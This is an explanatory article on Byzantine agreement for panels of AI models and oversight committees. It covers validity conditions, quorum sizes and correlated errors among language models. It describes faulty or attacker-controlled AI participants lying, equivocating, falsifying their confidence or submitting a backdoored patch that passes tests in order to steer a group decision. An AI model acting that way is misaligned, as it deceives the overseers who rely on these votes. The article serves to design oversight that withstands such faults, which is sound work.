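# How several AI systems or oversight committees can reach one decision within the range of their honest proposals

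## The problem and the basic terms

Byzantine agreement is a problem in distributed computing in which a group must settle on one decision even though some members may be broken, lie, or work together against the rest. Computer scientists first posed it for redundant processors, and it now also comes up in AI when several models answer one question, a panel of models grades another model's work, or several committees must approve one deployment. The honest members seldom propose exactly the same thing, so the group should reach a decision that the honest proposals support. It has to do this without knowing which proposals are honest.

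Suppose a company has to limit how many hours an AI agent may run unattended. It asks seven participants, some AI systems and some oversight committees, to propose a limit. Five answer honestly and say 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8. The other two are faulty and say 0 and 40. The company can't tell from the seven numbers which two to ignore.

Taking the mean is the obvious method, but it can give a result outside the range of the honest proposals. The seven numbers add up to 69, so their mean is about 9.9 hours, almost two hours above the highest honest proposal. The five honest proposals alone average 5.8 hours. A proposal larger than 40 would have moved the mean even further. A faulty participant that wanted a limit of 24 hours, and knew that the other six numbers add up to 29, could propose 7 × 24 − 29 = 139 and get exactly what it wanted. Capping the proposals reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate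 it. If the company accepts nothing above 24, two faulty participants that both propose 24 still bring the mean to 11 hours.

Weighting the proposals does not help either. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) gives the general proof, for a server that combines vectors from many workers. Let the rule multiply each proposal Vᵢ by a weight λᵢ and add up the results. A faulty participant with any weight λₙ other than zero can then force any outcome U by proposing

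Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

A smaller weight only means the lie has to be bigger. A weight of zero would work, but only if somebody already knows who is faulty.

### Terms

A *participant* is one AI system or committee that submits a proposal, and *n* is the number of participants, here seven. An *honest* participant follows the procedure and reports its own judgement. Every other participant is *faulty*, or *Byzantine*, whether it is a model that has crashed, a model that an attacker controls or a committee that lies. Several faulty participants may collude. The theory does not distinguish malice from malfunction, because a procedure that withstands the worst behaviour also withstands milder kinds. The designer assumes beforehand that at most *t* participants are faulty, and the procedure must withstand up to that many. In the example *t* = 2, so the guarantees lapse if a third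 participant is faulty.

An honest participant can still be wrong. The participant that said 8 may have badly overrated the agent, and all five honest participants may have relied on the same misleading test results. Perhaps nobody should leave this agent unattended at all, in which case the right answer is 0 and only a faulty participant gave it. No procedure for Byzantine agreement would discover that, because such procedures protect the honest participants' judgement from interference but don't check whether it is sound.

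Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2024), in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, set out the three properties that a procedure needs in their modern form. *Agreement* means that any two honest participants reach the same decision. *Termination* means that every honest participant reaches a decision or, if the procedure uses random choices, that the chance of still waiting shrinks to zero over time. *Validity* is a rule that determines which decisions the honest proposals allow. Validity makes the problem difficult, because the other two properties are easy to achieve without it. Participants who always answer 6, whatever anyone proposes, agree and finish without exchanging a message.

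For numbers, the *honest range* is everything from the lowest honest proposal to the highest, which in the example is 4 to 8 hours. For points in several dimensions, it is the set of all weighted averages of the honest proposals. *Convex validity* is the condition that the decision must lie in the honest range. A limit of 7.3 hours satisfies it even though nobody proposed 7.3, while a limit of 9.9 hours violates it. Convex validity is one of several validity conditions, and it does not suit every kind of proposal. Constantinescu and colleagues remark that a range is meaningless in a vote where the numbers merely stand for candidates.

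A *quorum* is the number of matching endorsements that a decision needs before it counts. With seven participants, of whom at most two are faulty (n = 7, t = 2), the quorum is five. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members, and at least one of those is honest. Two conflicting decisions could therefore both reach a quorum only if an honest participant endorsed both. In general, the quorum must be greater than (n + t)/2 to guarantee this overlap, and no greater than n − t, or the faulty participants could block every decision by staying silent. Both limits can be met only when n is greater than 3t, so tolerating two faults takes at least seven participants.

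A quorum alone does not produce a decision in the example. The most common proposal is 6, with two supporters, so participants who waited for five identical proposals would never decide. They first have to compute a candidate decision from the proposals, for instance by trimming the extremes, and then endorse it.

### Origins in computing and in social choice

In computing, the problem began with clocks and sensors. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, considered processors that hold slightly different readings and need one common value. Without faults, they noted, the processors can usually exchange readings and compute some kind of average. A faulty processor can prevent this from working by reporting one value to some processors and another value to the rest, which is now called *equivocation*. In the example, suppose the participant that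 said 40 said it only to some of the others and said 0 to the rest. Those who heard 40 compute a mean of 9.9, and those who heard 0 compute about 4.1. Using the middle value instead of the mean removes the extreme results, but the groups still disagree, since the first gets 6 and the second gets 5. Both figures lie in the honest range, so validity holds but agreement fails.

Pease and colleagues therefore asked that, before any averaging, all honest processors end up with the same list of values, one for each processor. The entry for an honest processor should be the value it really holds. They called this interactive consistency. Once the honest processors have the same list, they can all apply the same formula to it and will get the same answer.

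With four participants, one of them faulty, the method takes two rounds. In the first, each participant tells the others its own value. In the second, each passes on what it heard. Suppose the faulty participant, D, tells A and B that its value is 4 and tells C that it is 40. A then has three reports of D's value: 4 from D, 4 through B, and 40 through C. B likewise has two reports of 4 and one of 40. C has 40 from D and 4 through both A and B. All three take the majority and enter 4. If D had told them three different numbers, each would find no majority and enter an agreed blank. D also cannot misrepresent an honest participant's value, because two truthful reports outvote its one false report. For t faults the method needs t + 1 rounds, so the seven participants with t = 2 would need three.

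Three participants cannot do this if one of them is faulty. If C gives A and B different figures and makes each look like a liar to the other, neither A nor B can tell which of the other two is at fault. Pease and colleagues proved that, in general, n participants can tolerate t faulty ones only if n is at least 3t + 1, though authenticated messages relax the bound. According to a later note on their paper, people had generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a faulty one.

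The name came two years later, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem with generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors. Lamport has since written in a note on the paper that its main purpose was to assign the new name, but it is also the better place to see what the early theory left open. The generals must satisfy two conditions: all loyal generals adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues conceded that the second condition is hard to formalise, because it requires defining a bad plan, and they did not try. For a choice between attack and retreat, they could use a majority vote, because a few traitors can swing it only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither plan deserves to be called bad. This reasoning fails for hours, or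 for anything else with more than two possible values. They did observe that if their algorithms use medians, and an honest input device gives different processors slightly different readings, the common value stays within the range of those readings, which is close to the idea of the honest range.

Social choice theory studies what makes a combined decision good when voters have conflicting preferences and need one outcome. Researchers state properties that a voting rule ought to have, such as that an option should not win if every voter prefers some other available option to it, and then check which rules have them. Decades before the field had its name, the English statistician Galton (1907) proposed in a letter to *Nature* that juries should openly adopt the median when they estimate damages, and councils when they grant money. He argued that a majority of voters would consider any other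 figure too high or too low. In the example, the median is 6 hours, and six of the seven participants would call 9.9 hours too high. He also pointed out that removing one value shifts the median by only half a place but may greatly change the mean of a small group. The chapter *Statistical Investigations* in Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* includes his sharper criticism that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness."

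The two fields would treat the seven proposals differently. In social choice theory, the participant that said 0 is a voter with an unusual opinion, entitled to the same weight as anyone else, and the question is what a fair compromise would be. In distributed computing, some participants are liars and have no claim on the outcome, but the theory mostly leaves open how the honest ones should settle their differences. A group of AI systems and committees needs both approaches, because its honest members disagree for legitimate reasons and some of the others may be trying to exploit that disagreement.

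### Why the question arises for AI

The most direct way to apply Byzantine fault tolerance to AI is to run several models instead of one. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes giving the same input to 3t + 1 AI modules, where t is the number of faulty modules the system can tolerate. Each module works out an answer in isolation, and the system acts only on an answer that 2t + 1 of them endorse. Tolerating one fault therefore requires four modules and three endorsements. The paper cites the Space Shuttle as a precedent, since its four flight computers could vote out one that disagreed. Those four ran the same software, so a single bug could have caused errors in all of them, and a fifth computer with independently written software stood by as a backup. For the same reason, deVadoss and Artzt want modules with different architectures and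 training data, ideally from different vendors.

The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment, and its examples are less strict than its formulas. With five modules and one fault, it requires four endorsements but then lets the action go ahead after "at least 3 (or 4)". Three is too few, because two groups of three out of five may share only one member, and that member may be the faulty one. In another example, an AI assistant compares only three model instances. This can work if one trusted checker reads all three answers, since no instance can then equivocate, but the whole arrangement then depends on the checker.

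They acknowledge that tolerating one fault can take four times the computation, that voting adds delay, and that modules with a shared flaw in their objectives could "consistently agree on a bad decision". Their self-driving car example illustrates the risk of a bad decision, perhaps more than they intended. Four modules see a plastic bag on the road, one sees a person, and the car drives on. If the one module is right, the vote has suppressed the only correct answer. When no quorum forms, an agent without an approved time limit can stay switched off, but a car at speed has no such neutral state.

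When AI models act as a panel of judges, the proposals to be combined are numerical scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) has worker agents write answers in parallel while evaluator agents score and rank them independently. It avoids having a leader propose an answer for the others to confirm, because an attacker can target the leader, and each failed leader requires another round of slow model calls. Combining the scores then requires a robust rule, because one evaluator that gives absurd scores can shift an average by any amount.

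deVadoss and Artzt suggest research into weighting each model's proposal by the confidence it reports. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that a faulty agent may falsify its confidence too. If the participant that proposed 40 hours claims ten times the confidence of each of the others, the weighted mean rises from 9.9 to 26.8 hours.

The classical proofs assume that an honest processor executes its algorithm exactly, but a language model that receives the procedure as a prompt may fail to carry it out even without an attacker. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports that groups of models with no stake in the outcome reached consensus less reliably as the groups grew, even when no member was faulty. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) saw prompted agents fail to agree in settings where the theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists.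 Agreement improved when the agents were wrapped in filters from the classical theory. A model that garbles the procedure is faulty under the strict definition, so a designer who counts only attackers will set t too low.

Committees may have decisions to make at many points besides final approval. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find joint decisions at nearly every stage of an AI system's development: whether to build it for a given use, which data to collect, how to label them, which architecture and training objectives to choose, which values to align the system with, whether to deploy it, and which sources and principles should guide it in operation. The limit on unattended hours resembles what they call a numerical threshold, a value that stakeholders fix in advance as a condition of their consent. They recommend setting such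 thresholds by procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. Choosing which quantities to measure is a different task, closer to electing a committee, and they know of no earlier work on choosing the measures and their thresholds together. They also expect disputes after the thresholds are set, because it may be unclear whether a finished system has met them, and settling this may take a further joint decision. Their formal model has n stakeholders with stated preferences, but no t. It offers ways to judge how well a system respects those preferences, but does not specify how many stakeholders could be lying before its results become meaningless.

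## Choosing the condition the decision must meet

A validity condition works like a lookup table. Each row lists the honest participants, their proposals and the decisions the condition allows in that case. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) writes the table as a function, val. Its input is an *input configuration* c, a list of at least n − t honest participants with their proposals, and its output, val(c), is the non-empty set of allowed decisions. For the seven participants who propose a limit on unattended hours, c holds the five honest proposals 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8, and convex validity allows everything from 4 to 8. The participants can't look up the right row because none of them knows which five are honest.

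One condition is stronger than another if it allows only decisions that the other allows too. Stronger conditions protect the honest participants better, but they may need a larger group or be impossible to meet. At the other extreme, a condition is trivial if one decision appears in every row, because a group can meet it by always giving that answer. The conditions below are listed roughly from weak to strong, though some in the middle can't be ranked against each other.

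### The conditions from weakest to strongest

*Weak validity* applies only when all n participants are honest and all propose the same value v:

val(c) = {v} if c contains all n participants and all of them propose v; otherwise every possible decision.

Weak validity suits redundant copies of one program, which give identical outputs unless something has broken and can then fall back on a safe default. It is useless for participants with opinions, because if six honest participants propose 4 hours and the seventh is faulty, it allows a decision of 400 hours.

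Even under weak validity, the number of messages a deterministic procedure needs still grows at least with the square of t. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) proves this for every non-trivial condition. The one real gain from weakening the condition this far is that the group can tolerate more faulty members. If messages arrive on time and carry signatures that nobody can forge, a group can achieve weak validity for any t below n, whereas the next condition needs an honest majority.

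The traditional condition, *strong unanimity*, requires that if all honest participants propose v, the decision is v, whatever the faulty ones do. If the honest participants differ at all, it allows any decision. This is enough for a yes-or-no question, because when honest participants disagree, each answer has been proposed by at least one of them.

Strong unanimity can fail badly when there are more than two possible values. Constantinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a group that has to agree on the temperature of a room. Suppose five honest sensors read 20.8, 20.9, 21.0, 21.2 and 21.3 degrees, and two faulty ones both report 35.0. Because the honest readings differ, strong unanimity places no limit on the decision, and 35.0 is allowed. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) describes a classical procedure that would produce this result. It starts from interactive consistency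 and has each participant output the most frequent value on the shared list. If the five honest sensors had all read 21.0, the result would be 21.0. Here the most frequent value is 35.0, which appears twice while the others appear once each, so the procedure satisfies strong unanimity but outputs a value about 14 degrees too high. Rounding to whole degrees would fix this case, but honest readings on either side of 21.5 would round to different values, and strong unanimity would again place no limit on the decision.

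*Intrusion tolerance* closes this gap by letting the group abstain. As Mostéfaoui and Raynal (2015) define it in *Asynchronous Byzantine Systems*, the decision must be either a value that an honest participant proposed or a special value ⊥, which means "no decision", and it cannot be ⊥ when the honest participants all propose the same value. Suppose the seven participants must choose an auditor, and the honest ones propose A, A, A, B and C while the faulty ones both propose E. Once everyone has the same list, any name with at least t + 1 = 3 supporters must have an honest supporter, so the group can safely choose A. If the honest proposals were A, A, B, C and D, no name would reach three and the group would abstain, whereas a rule that picks the most frequent name might choose E.

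It matters that the supporter is honest. *Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems* (Correia, Veronese and colleagues, 2010) lists another common definition, which requires only that some participant proposed the decision. Under that definition, the group could choose E because a single faulty participant proposed it, even if every honest participant wants A. *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Early Stopping, Optimal Resilience and Polynomial Complexity* (2015) gives a protocol that meets a stricter condition, in which any decision other than ⊥ has at least t + 1 honest supporters. On a shared list of seven, that takes five matching proposals, since two of the five could come from faulty participants.

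Intrusion tolerance fails on quantities in the opposite way to strong unanimity. The five honest thermometers all differ, so no reading has three supporters and the group abstains, even though about 21 degrees would be a sensible answer. The condition also doesn't limit how readily a group may abstain, so a procedure that abstains whenever honest members disagree at all still satisfies it.

*Convex validity* solves the temperature problem by allowing any decision from 20.8 to 21.3. *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* (Dufay, Ghinea and Paramonov, 2026) gives price reports, sensor readings and updates to a machine learning model as examples where honest proposals are close but seldom equal. Strong unanimity is least useful in such cases.

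Convex validity can allow a bad decision when values in the middle of the honest range are worse than those at either end. Suppose a company must choose when to take a service offline, and three honest participants propose 03:00 while two propose 23:00. Convex validity allows noon because 12 lies between 3 and 23, even though noon is when most people use the service. The honest range may also be wide when its middle is harmless. In the example of unattended hours, it includes 8 hours, which four of the five honest participants consider too long.

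*Median validity* narrows the range of allowed decisions. *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity* (Stolz and Wattenhofer, 2016) requires a decision close to the median of the honest proposals. How close depends on t, the number of faults the group must tolerate. The decision must be the true median when t is zero, but it can fall anywhere in the honest range when t is the largest value that n ≥ 3t + 1 permits, as with seven participants and two faults.

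A group that already has a shared list can do better than this minimum by taking the median of the whole list. Two faulty participants can then shift the result by at most one place among the five honest proposals, from the third to the second or the fourth, so the limit on unattended hours would be between 5 and 6. But neighboring honest proposals can differ widely in value. In the maintenance example, if both faulty participants propose 12, the sorted list is 3, 3, 3, 12, 12, 23, 23, and its median is noon. Closeness to the median is therefore a poor guarantee when honest proposals form two clusters, although it works well when they form one.

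A group may want a decision near the low or high end of the honest proposals instead of the middle. In *Byzantine Agreement with Interval Validity*, Melnyk and Wattenhofer consider an auction in which seven bids run from $20 to $2,000 and some bidders lie. Their condition requires a decision close to the k-th smallest honest proposal, for a k chosen in advance. A company that fears long unattended runs more than short ones could set k = 2 and aim for the second-lowest honest limit, which is 5 hours here.

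*Honest-input validity* is the strictest of these conditions: the decision must be a value that an honest participant proposed, and the group may not abstain. In the notation,

val(c) = {v : some honest participant in c proposed v}.

Requiring the decision to match an honest participant's proposal would be right for a choice between complete designs, where a mixture of two designs is worthless and the group must build something. For a temperature it is needlessly strict, since it forbids 21.1 just because no sensor read that value. It also doesn't depend on how much support a proposal has, so the group could still choose 8 hours when only one honest participant proposed it. The larger problem is that most groups cannot meet this condition, for a reason that also applies to several of the others.

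### External validity

*External validity* requires the decision to pass a test, valid(v), that every participant can run, whereas the conditions so far compare the decision with the honest proposals. Civit and colleagues explain that blockchains came to rely on it because the computers that maintain a blockchain each assemble a block of pending transactions, and the honest ones rarely assemble the same block. Strong unanimity guarantees nothing when the honest blocks differ, so a faulty computer could get a block with incorrectly signed transactions accepted. Checking every signature prevents this, whoever proposed the block. The same approach suits AI systems that write code or proofs, since any participant can compile a patch and run its tests, or run a proof through a proof checker.

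External validity protects only against faults that the test detects. If a faulty participant submits a patch that passes every test but opens a back door, that patch is as acceptable under this condition as the one all five honest participants agreed on. Similarly, a plausibility test that accepts room temperatures between −10 and 50 degrees would accept the false reading of 35.0.

The lookup table does not represent external validity well. If some fixed transaction is valid, it belongs in every row, which makes the condition look trivial, as though the group could always choose that transaction without communicating. In practice, participants can't forge the customer's signature, so they must first receive the transaction from somebody. Likewise, a group can't adopt a working patch before someone has written it. Civit and colleagues note that, as far as they know, every existing algorithm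 for external validity also satisfies weak validity. A designer can likewise pair a test with one of the conditions above, so that the test excludes bad proposals and the other condition ties the choice to what honest participants want.

### When a group can meet a condition

Suppose three committees, A, B and C, vote on whether to deploy a system. At most one is faulty, messages may take arbitrarily long, and the company wants strong unanimity. A votes yes, B votes no, and nothing arrives from C. A and B can't wait forever, since C may be faulty and never answer.

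Two other explanations fit what they see. B may be faulty, while C is honest but slow and about to vote yes. Both honest votes are then yes, so only yes is allowed. Or A may be faulty, while C is honest and about to vote no, so only no is allowed. The evidence is the same in both cases, but no decision is right in both. No procedure can therefore give the company strong unanimity with three committees.

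Civit and colleagues turn this argument into a general test. They call two input configurations *similar* if they share at least one participant and every shared participant makes the same proposal in both. The configuration {A yes, B no} is similar to {A yes, C yes} and also to {B no, C no}. The *similarity condition* requires that, for every configuration of n − t participants, all the configurations similar to it share at least one allowed decision, and that a program can compute such a decision. The example fails the test because yes is the only decision allowed for {A yes, C yes} and no is the only one allowed for {B no, C no}.

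A fourth committee removes the difficulty. With n = 4 and t = 1, the group can act on three votes. If those votes are yes, no and yes, at least one yes came from an honest committee, because at most one committee is dishonest. The honest committees therefore weren't unanimous for no, and the group can decide yes.

The similarity condition is necessary when messages can be late. Civit and colleagues prove that it is also sufficient when n is greater than 3t and the network eventually becomes reliable. In their procedure, the participants first agree on a list of n − t proposals. Each then applies the same function to the list to find a decision that every configuration similar to it allows. The true configuration of honest participants is always similar to the list, so it allows the decision too. When n is 3t or less, the similarity condition is no longer sufficient. Weak validity satisfies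 it, but no procedure can achieve weak validity in such a network, and only trivial conditions can be achieved.

If every message arrives within a known time, a participant that stays silent must be faulty, not just slow. But a faulty participant can still follow the procedure and invent its proposal. Civit and colleagues therefore define the *containment condition*. For any list of proposals, some decision must be allowed under every list made by removing up to t participants, and a program must be able to find that decision. When participants can sign their messages, a group can achieve a non-trivial condition exactly when that condition passes this test. Without signatures, the number of participants, n, must also exceed 3t.

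Strong unanimity fails the test in a group of four with t = 2 when two participants propose 0 and two propose 1. If the two who proposed 1 are struck out, only 0 is allowed, and if the two who proposed 0 are struck out, only 1 is allowed, so no decision is allowed in both cases. Even with signatures, strong unanimity therefore needs n to be greater than 2t.

For convex validity, the test yields an interval called the safe area. The full list of proposed hours is 0, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 40. Striking out the two highest leaves a range of 0 to 6, and striking out the two lowest leaves 5 to 40. Only values from 5 to 6 stay in the range whichever two proposals are struck out, so this is the safe area. A procedure that guarantees convex validity must decide between 5 and 6 even when all seven participants are honest, including the two who proposed 0 and 40. Constantinescu and colleagues prove that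 any procedure that meets a condition also meets the stricter condition produced by this striking out, so protection against liars always reduces the influence of honest outliers.

Constantinescu and colleagues extend both tests to groups that don't know in advance whether their network is punctual. A matching similarity condition is again necessary, and it is sufficient if the group is large enough for both kinds of network. The researchers assume that the procedure never breaks its guarantee. They expect that procedures allowed to fail with some small probability could tolerate more faults, but leave the question open. The impossibility results therefore may not apply to a designer who can accept a rare failure.

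### Why a group cannot always pick an honest proposal

The containment test shows how many participants honest-input validity requires. Suppose there are n participants, at most t of them faulty, and all see the same list of proposals, drawn from m possible values. A value with t or fewer supporters might have been proposed only by faulty participants, so the group needs a value with at least t + 1 supporters. If n is greater than m × t, such a value must exist, because n proposals cannot be spread over m values with at most t on each. If n is m × t or less, the proposals can be spread that way, and then no value is safe.

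With t = 2, three options therefore need at least 7 participants and five need at least 11. Temperatures from 15.0 to 25.0 degrees in steps of 0.1 give 101 possible values, which would require 203 thermometers. Neiger (1993) showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* that the number of honest participants required depends on the number of possible values in this way. For text or finely measured quantities, the requirement can't realistically be met. The figures above are for the worst case, and a group of seven with five options will often find one that three participants support. Under intrusion tolerance, the group chooses such an option if there is one and abstains otherwise.

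Convex validity needs no extra participants as the list of options grows, but a range is meaningful only if a value between two others is also a compromise between them. Hours and temperatures usually meet that requirement, but identification numbers never do, so numbering the options does not avoid the problem. Suppose there are five candidate models, numbered alphabetically, and the honest participants want either model 1 or model 5. The range from 1 to 5 includes model 3, which no honest participant proposed and which may be the worst of the five. If someone renames the models so that the two favourites become 1 and 2, the range no longer includes that model, although nobody has changed their mind.

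### Which condition suits which kind of proposal

For a *quantity*, convex validity is the minimum requirement if intermediate values are acceptable. If honest proposals normally cluster, requiring closeness to the median is better because it keeps a faulty participant from pushing the result to the edge of the range. If an error in one direction does more harm, the group can aim for a rank above or below the median instead. If the proposals may fall into two camps, as with the maintenance hour, the group should vote first on the camp and then on the number.

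If the decision is an *allocation*, the designer must choose between two meanings of "range". Suppose three honest participants divide 100 hours of testing among three risks and propose (60, 20, 20), (20, 60, 20) and (20, 20, 60). If each figure only has to lie within its own range, (20, 20, 20) is allowed, even though it assigns only 60 of the 100 hours. Dufay and colleagues call this box convexity and distinguish it from straight-line convexity, which allows only weighted averages of whole proposals. Every weighted average of the three proposals adds up to 100, so straight-line convexity is the right choice for a fixed budget. It generally requires more participants for each fault, because its Helly number grows with the number of dimensions, while that of box convexity stays at 2.

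Strong unanimity is enough for a choice between two named options. With more options, intrusion tolerance is usually the best condition a small group can meet, and the company must decide beforehand what happens if the group abstains. If some options would be intolerable to somebody, a variant that Correia and colleagues describe may fit better. Each participant submits a set of good decisions and a set of bad ones. The group must avoid the bad ones and choose a decision that an honest participant proposed as good. A designer would have to limit these vetoes, since a faulty participant could otherwise declare everything bad.

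Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, so honest participants will rarely submit the same ranking. With that many possible rankings, an honest-input guarantee against two faults would require 241 participants. Pareto validity is more useful because it preserves every comparison on which the honest participants agree, even if their full rankings differ.

Text fits none of the conditions neatly. Two honest drafts hardly ever match word for word, so strong unanimity rarely guarantees anything and intrusion tolerance leads to constant abstention. There is also no obvious range between two paragraphs. External validity helps where a machine can check the content, as with code. Otherwise, the group can agree on a list of drafts before choosing one. Correia and colleagues describe a condition for such lists, vector validity, which requires at least t + 1 entries to come from honest participants.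 The group can also break the drafts into separate claims and vote yes or no on each, because strong unanimity ensures that every answer has an honest supporter only when there are two options.

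## Estimating how many participants may fail

The guarantees described so far hold only while at most t participants are faulty, so a designer needs to know how many faults the group can tolerate and how many are likely. The number it can tolerate depends on the network and on whether messages are signed. The likely number depends on the participants, and it is hard to estimate for AI systems because they can fail together even when nobody has tampered with them.

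### How many faults the network allows

Without signatures, a group needs n > 3t even if every message arrives on time, and Constantinescu and colleagues prove that this limit holds even for procedures that make random choices. With unforgeable signatures and messages that arrive on time, strong unanimity needs only n > 2t, an honest majority.

If messages can be arbitrarily late, the requirement is again n > 3t, even with signatures, because a participant that hasn't answered may be faulty or just slow. A procedure for such a network also has to use random choices to tolerate any faults.

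A designer who doesn't know which kind of network to expect can set two limits on the number of faulty participants, t_s for a punctual network and a smaller or equal t_a for a late one. With signatures, the number of participants, n, must exceed 2t_s + t_a. Participants can wait for only n − t_s answers, and any two groups of that size share at least n − 2t_s members. At least one shared member must be honest even when messages are late, so n − 2t_s must exceed t_a. Seven participants can therefore tolerate two faults in either network, or three in a punctual network and none in a late one. Without signatures, n must exceed 3t_s.

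This bound applies even to weak validity. In a punctual network with signatures, seven participants can achieve weak validity even if six are faulty. If the same procedure must also work when messages are late and everyone is honest, it can tolerate only three faults in the punctual network.

All these figures are minimums. Some kinds of proposal, such as points in several dimensions, need more participants for each one that may fail, and the requirements also change when participants use a shared record.

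### When honest participants make the same mistake

The network thresholds don't indicate what t should be for a given group of AI systems. Counting only the participants that an attacker might control and those that might crash or garble the procedure would miss participants that follow the procedure but approve something they shouldn't. In an example from *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), an operator proposes letting a read-only account alter a live system in a company's computing infrastructure. Several AI validators examine the same request, policy and evidence. Each signs its answer, replies on time and tells everyone the same thing. A quorum approves the change, although it breaches a boundary meant to keep the live system isolated.

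Every participant in this example was honest, but they were all wrong at the same time, perhaps because they shared a model, training data, a prompt, a search tool or a misleading document. He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem. The result is the same as if the participants had colluded.

Counting votes cannot distinguish a safe proposal from an unsafe one that all the participants misjudged, because they could cast the same signed votes for either. If a rule based only on votes approves the safe proposal, it must also approve the unsafe one when the votes are the same. He and Yu conclude that the group also needs a reliable test of the proposal itself, a trusted checker, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest participants are likely to make the same mistake.

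They develop the last option by adding two budgets to t. The first, *e*, limits coherent wrong endorsement, in which honest participants endorse the same wrong proposal. The designer picks a small probability δ and sets *e* to the smallest number for which the chance of having more than *e* mistaken endorsers is at most δ. If δ is 5% and *e* is 3, there is at most a 5% chance that more than three honest participants endorse a given wrong proposal.

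The second budget, *u*, limits how many honest participants can fail to give usable support to a good proposal because they wrongly reject it, abstain, answer too late or answer in a form that the procedure can't match with the others. Its definition uses a probability ε in the same way as the first budget's. The two budgets are separate because scattered errors have a different effect from shared ones. If six participants give six different wrong answers, no wrong answer comes close to a quorum, but the right answer may not reach one either.

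### Choosing the quorum

He and Yu derive three constraints on the quorum q for a vote on a fixed proposal:

- q > t + e. A wrong proposal can collect t endorsements from faulty participants and e from mistaken honest ones, and these together must not reach the quorum.
- q > (n + t)/2. This is the usual overlap condition, which keeps two conflicting decisions from both reaching the quorum. Honest participants who are mistaken do no harm here, because each of them still endorses only one of the two.
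- q ≤ n − t − u. The usual upper limit of n − t falls by u, because a good proposal must also be able to pass without the honest participants that give no usable support.

Suppose ten participants vote on a deployment, with t = 1, e = 3 and u = 2. The first constraint requires q > 4, the second q > 5.5 and the third q ≤ 7, so the quorum can be 6 or 7. He and Yu's formula for whole numbers gives the same range. Its lower limit is the larger of ⌊t + e⌋ + 1 = 5 and ⌊(n + t)/2⌋ + 1 = 6, and its upper limit is ⌊n − t − u⌋ = 7. A quorum of 7 protects better against a wrong approval, while 6 leaves one vote to spare for a good proposal.

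If e is 6, the first constraint requires q > 7 and the third still requires q ≤ 7, so no quorum works. Six mistaken participants and one liar could approve a wrong proposal with a quorum of 7. With a quorum of 8, one silent participant and two mistaken rejections could block a good proposal.

Adding participants helps only if the new ones don't share the mistake. Together, the constraints require n > 2t + e + u and n > 3t + 2u, where n is the size of the group. With e = 6, an eleventh participant would make a quorum of 8 possible. But if it is another copy of the model that causes the shared error, e rises to 7 and the group needs a twelfth. He and Yu prove a related lower limit on the risk. If there is a 2% chance that all copies of a model endorse a wrong proposal together, and the copies can reach the quorum by themselves, the chance of a wrong approval is at least 2% however many copies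 the designer adds.

A simpler method treats every mistaken participant as fully faulty, which requires n ≥ 3(t + e) + 1. For t = 1 and e = 3, that means 13 participants. With separate budgets and u = 2, eight participants are enough, using a quorum of 5. The smaller number depends on honest participants never endorsing two conflicting decisions, which is plausible if ordinary software casts the vote instead of the model.

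The separate budgets apply to votes for or against a fixed proposal. A group that combines numbers needs the more cautious count, because honest participants who share a large error widen the honest range, and convex validity then allows the wrong value. The designer has to count those participants in t to rule that value out.

With t = 2, the company's seven participants can tolerate very few mistakes even in a simple vote. Their quorum has to be 5, so e can be at most 2 and u must be 0. If both faulty participants stay silent, a single honest participant can block a good proposal by wrongly rejecting it.

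### Evidence that participants fail together

Condorcet's jury theorem is the origin of the idea that a majority vote between two options becomes steadily more reliable as the group grows. The theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that voters' errors are independent. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, extends it to agents that abstain when they doubt their own competence, but still assumes that their private judgements are independent.

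In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and a system takes the majority of the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether such programs fail independently (recounted in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, without consulting one another. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometric calculations.

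Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 preliminary tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The same few bugs appeared in programs from different tools and in different languages, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

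Voting still cut failures by about two thirds. On average, single programs failed on 387 of the million inputs and majority votes among three failed on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group of three would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

A wider study of generated code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026), found a similar shortfall. It tested twelve models on 224 problems in five programming languages. Majority votes among three or five programs improved reliability 43% to 44% as much as they would have if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%.

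Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, matched on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. On a four-option question, models that picked among the wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

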